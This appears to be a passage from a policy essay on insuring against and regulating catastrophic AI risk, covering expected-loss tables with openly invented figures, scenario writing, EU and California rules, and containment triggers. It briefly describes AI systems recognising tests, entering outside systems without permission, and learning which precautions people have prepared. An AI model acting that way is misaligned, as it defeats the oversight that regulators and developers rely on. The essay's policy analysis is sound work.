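The average yearly loss from each kind of catastrophe is its yearly frequency multiplied by the average loss when it happens. The table calculates this for three events that have never happened, using invented figures.

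| Event | Yearly probability | Loss | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-run attack stops a country's payments | 0.5% | $20 billion | $0.1 billion |
| AI agents disable services in several countries | 0.2% | $100 billion | $0.2 billion |
| AI helps someone start a pandemic | 0.1% | $1,000 billion | $1.0 billion |
| All three | about 0.8% | | $1.3 billion |

An analyst who used only the historical record would estimate the average loss at zero, because none of these three events has happened. Waiting for more data would not help much. If the probabilities stayed the same, there would be a 67% chance that none of them happened in the next 50 years, and the analyst would still estimate zero.

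Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work separately. Someone who has spent weeks working out a cause for every step of a story will tend to find it likely. An underwriter who did not write it can more easily conclude that it is gripping but almost impossible. They think this separation protects against exaggerated fears as well as complacency. It fails if the underwriters share the writers' fears, and they concede that someone who had never speculated might then have a better estimate.

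### Is $1.3 billion a real number?

The obvious objection is that the total in the table is falsely precise. Nobody knows whether the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is 0.1% a year, and multiplying that guess by another guess still produces a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of AI forecasts applies here too. If the chance were 0.01%, the total would fall to $0.4 billion, and if it were 1%, the total would rise to $10.3 billion.

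Carpenter and colleagues accept that an imagined catastrophe offers "no reality check". They model the underwriters' mistakes as random errors that average to zero, which make the estimate less certain but don't bias it. This assumption is the weakest part of the proposal, because underwriters who read the same newspapers and trust the same experts could all be wrong in the same direction, and adding more underwriters would not correct the error.

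Still, an estimate of zero is just as precise and has even less support. As with the emergency planner's exercise and monitoring centre, a rough range can settle some decisions but not others, so the agency should publish the range and not just the $1.3 billion. Under Van Dantzig's method, a tenfold error changed the height of a dike by less than a metre, but here it can change whether a precaution is worth buying at all.

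The stories may be more useful than the totals. Carpenter and colleagues recommend that each story include a point at which somebody could have prevented the disaster. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a poison. The agency could propose a rule in advance, such as having the police check laboratories whenever a system receives such requests. But publishing the story might help attackers, or teach a misaligned AI system which actions people have prepared for. Some stories might have to stay secret, which would make them harder for outsiders to criticise.

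Nobody has yet run the full procedure for AI, and its inventors suggest that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

### What binds AI companies now

In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send the EU's AI Office a framework for managing those risks, to consider loss of control as one of them, and to develop scenarios for the risks they identify. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the act's rules for such models. But each company writes its own scenarios and decides which risks are acceptable, whereas the Federal Reserve writes the recession scenario for its stress tests of banks.

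Under SB 53, California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own published frameworks, which is a small sum for a company like Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company has promised only that it "may consider" a pause, it would probably not violate its framework by deciding against one.

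Both laws therefore depend heavily on what companies put in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Ideally, a framework would state how much risk the company accepts, which test result would show that the risk had grown, and which safeguard must then be in place. Every company scored below 25% on stating the risk it accepts. Many used words such as "severe" without defining them. Some measured their risks relative to those of competitors, so standards could slip across the whole industry at once.

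These scores have limits. The criteria adapt an earlier proposal that also came from SaferAI. The researchers assessed documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Companies have also had a year since then to revise their frameworks. But Stelling and colleagues found that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are not simply the result of an impossible standard.

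National risk registers require less of institutions. An entry can give a worried official something to cite, but it doesn't commit anyone to a response. In 2023 British officials listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge, and didn't give it its own emergency scenario. The US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks in 2022, and RAND's 2024 report covered AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics.

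The table compares these arrangements with the older ones.

| Procedure | Must someone answer? | Is there a trigger? | Is there money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch flood standards | Yes, the water authority | Yes, the signal value | Yes, but not enough |
| American bank stress tests | Yes, the bank | Yes, but suspended for 2026 | Yes, the bank's own capital |
| Red teams | Usually not | No | No |
| British risk register | No | No | No |
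| Dark speculation, as proposed | No | No | Only for the exercise |
| EU code of practice | Yes, the company | The company sets its own | No, but there are fines |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, the company | The company sets its own | No, but there are small fines |

### Must the danger be imminent?

Some proposals would let the government intervene only very late. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

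There is a case for requiring some proof from officials before they can block a model. Blocking one can cost a company a great deal and deprive its customers of something useful, and officials can act abruptly, as the Commerce Department did with its order in June. The Tokyo High Court likewise demanded strong evidence before it would say that TEPCO's directors should have shut down their plants.

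Requiring danger to be "imminent" can block precautions that the cost-loss rule would justify, because the requirement is about timing and the rule is about probability. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss within the next five years. The expected loss is $10 billion, which would justify expensive precautions, but an official could not say on any particular day that the catastrophe was about to happen. A law could instead let officials order another test on reasonable suspicion and require proof of imminent danger only for the harshest measures.

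### A signal value for AI

The Dutch practice of starting work before a dike becomes unsafe would suit AI well, because the hazard grows quickly. Suppose a regulator requires strong containment for any agent that can complete 160-hour tasks on its own, and companies need 14 months to build that containment. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every seven months, it will quadruple during those 14 months, so work must start when agents can complete 40-hour tasks. If it doubles every three and a half months, work must start at 10 hours. A company that waits until its model reaches 160 hours will have to either stop for 14 months or break the rule.

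Tests alone would make a poor trigger because some models can recognise them. A regulator could also use triggers that are harder to fake, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission, and specify in advance what response each one would require.

Financial reserves are harder to arrange for AI. A bank can hold capital against a bad recession, but no company could hold enough to cover a loss of $1 trillion, and capital would be useless after human extinction. It would make more sense for companies to reserve staff and computing power for safety work that starts when the trigger is reached.

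The 90% subsidy also gives Dutch water authorities little reason to hide a weak dike, because it covers most of the repair. Fines cannot do the same for AI companies. A company that finds a dangerous capability bears the whole cost of the delay, which gives it a reason to set its thresholds high or test lightly. Few taxpayers would want to compensate some of the world's richest companies for that cost. A levy on the companies could instead pay independent testers, who would lose nothing by reporting that a model had reached the threshold.

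A duty to answer warnings would cost little, and governments could introduce it much sooner. When someone with relevant evidence submitted a scenario, a named official would have 90 days to accept it, or to reject it and state what evidence would change the decision. The official would publish the reply unless it revealed something dangerous. Japan's nuclear regulator had no such duty in 2002, when it let TEPCO put off dealing with the tsunami assessment. Under this rule, an official would have had to explain in a signed statement why the plant could wait.
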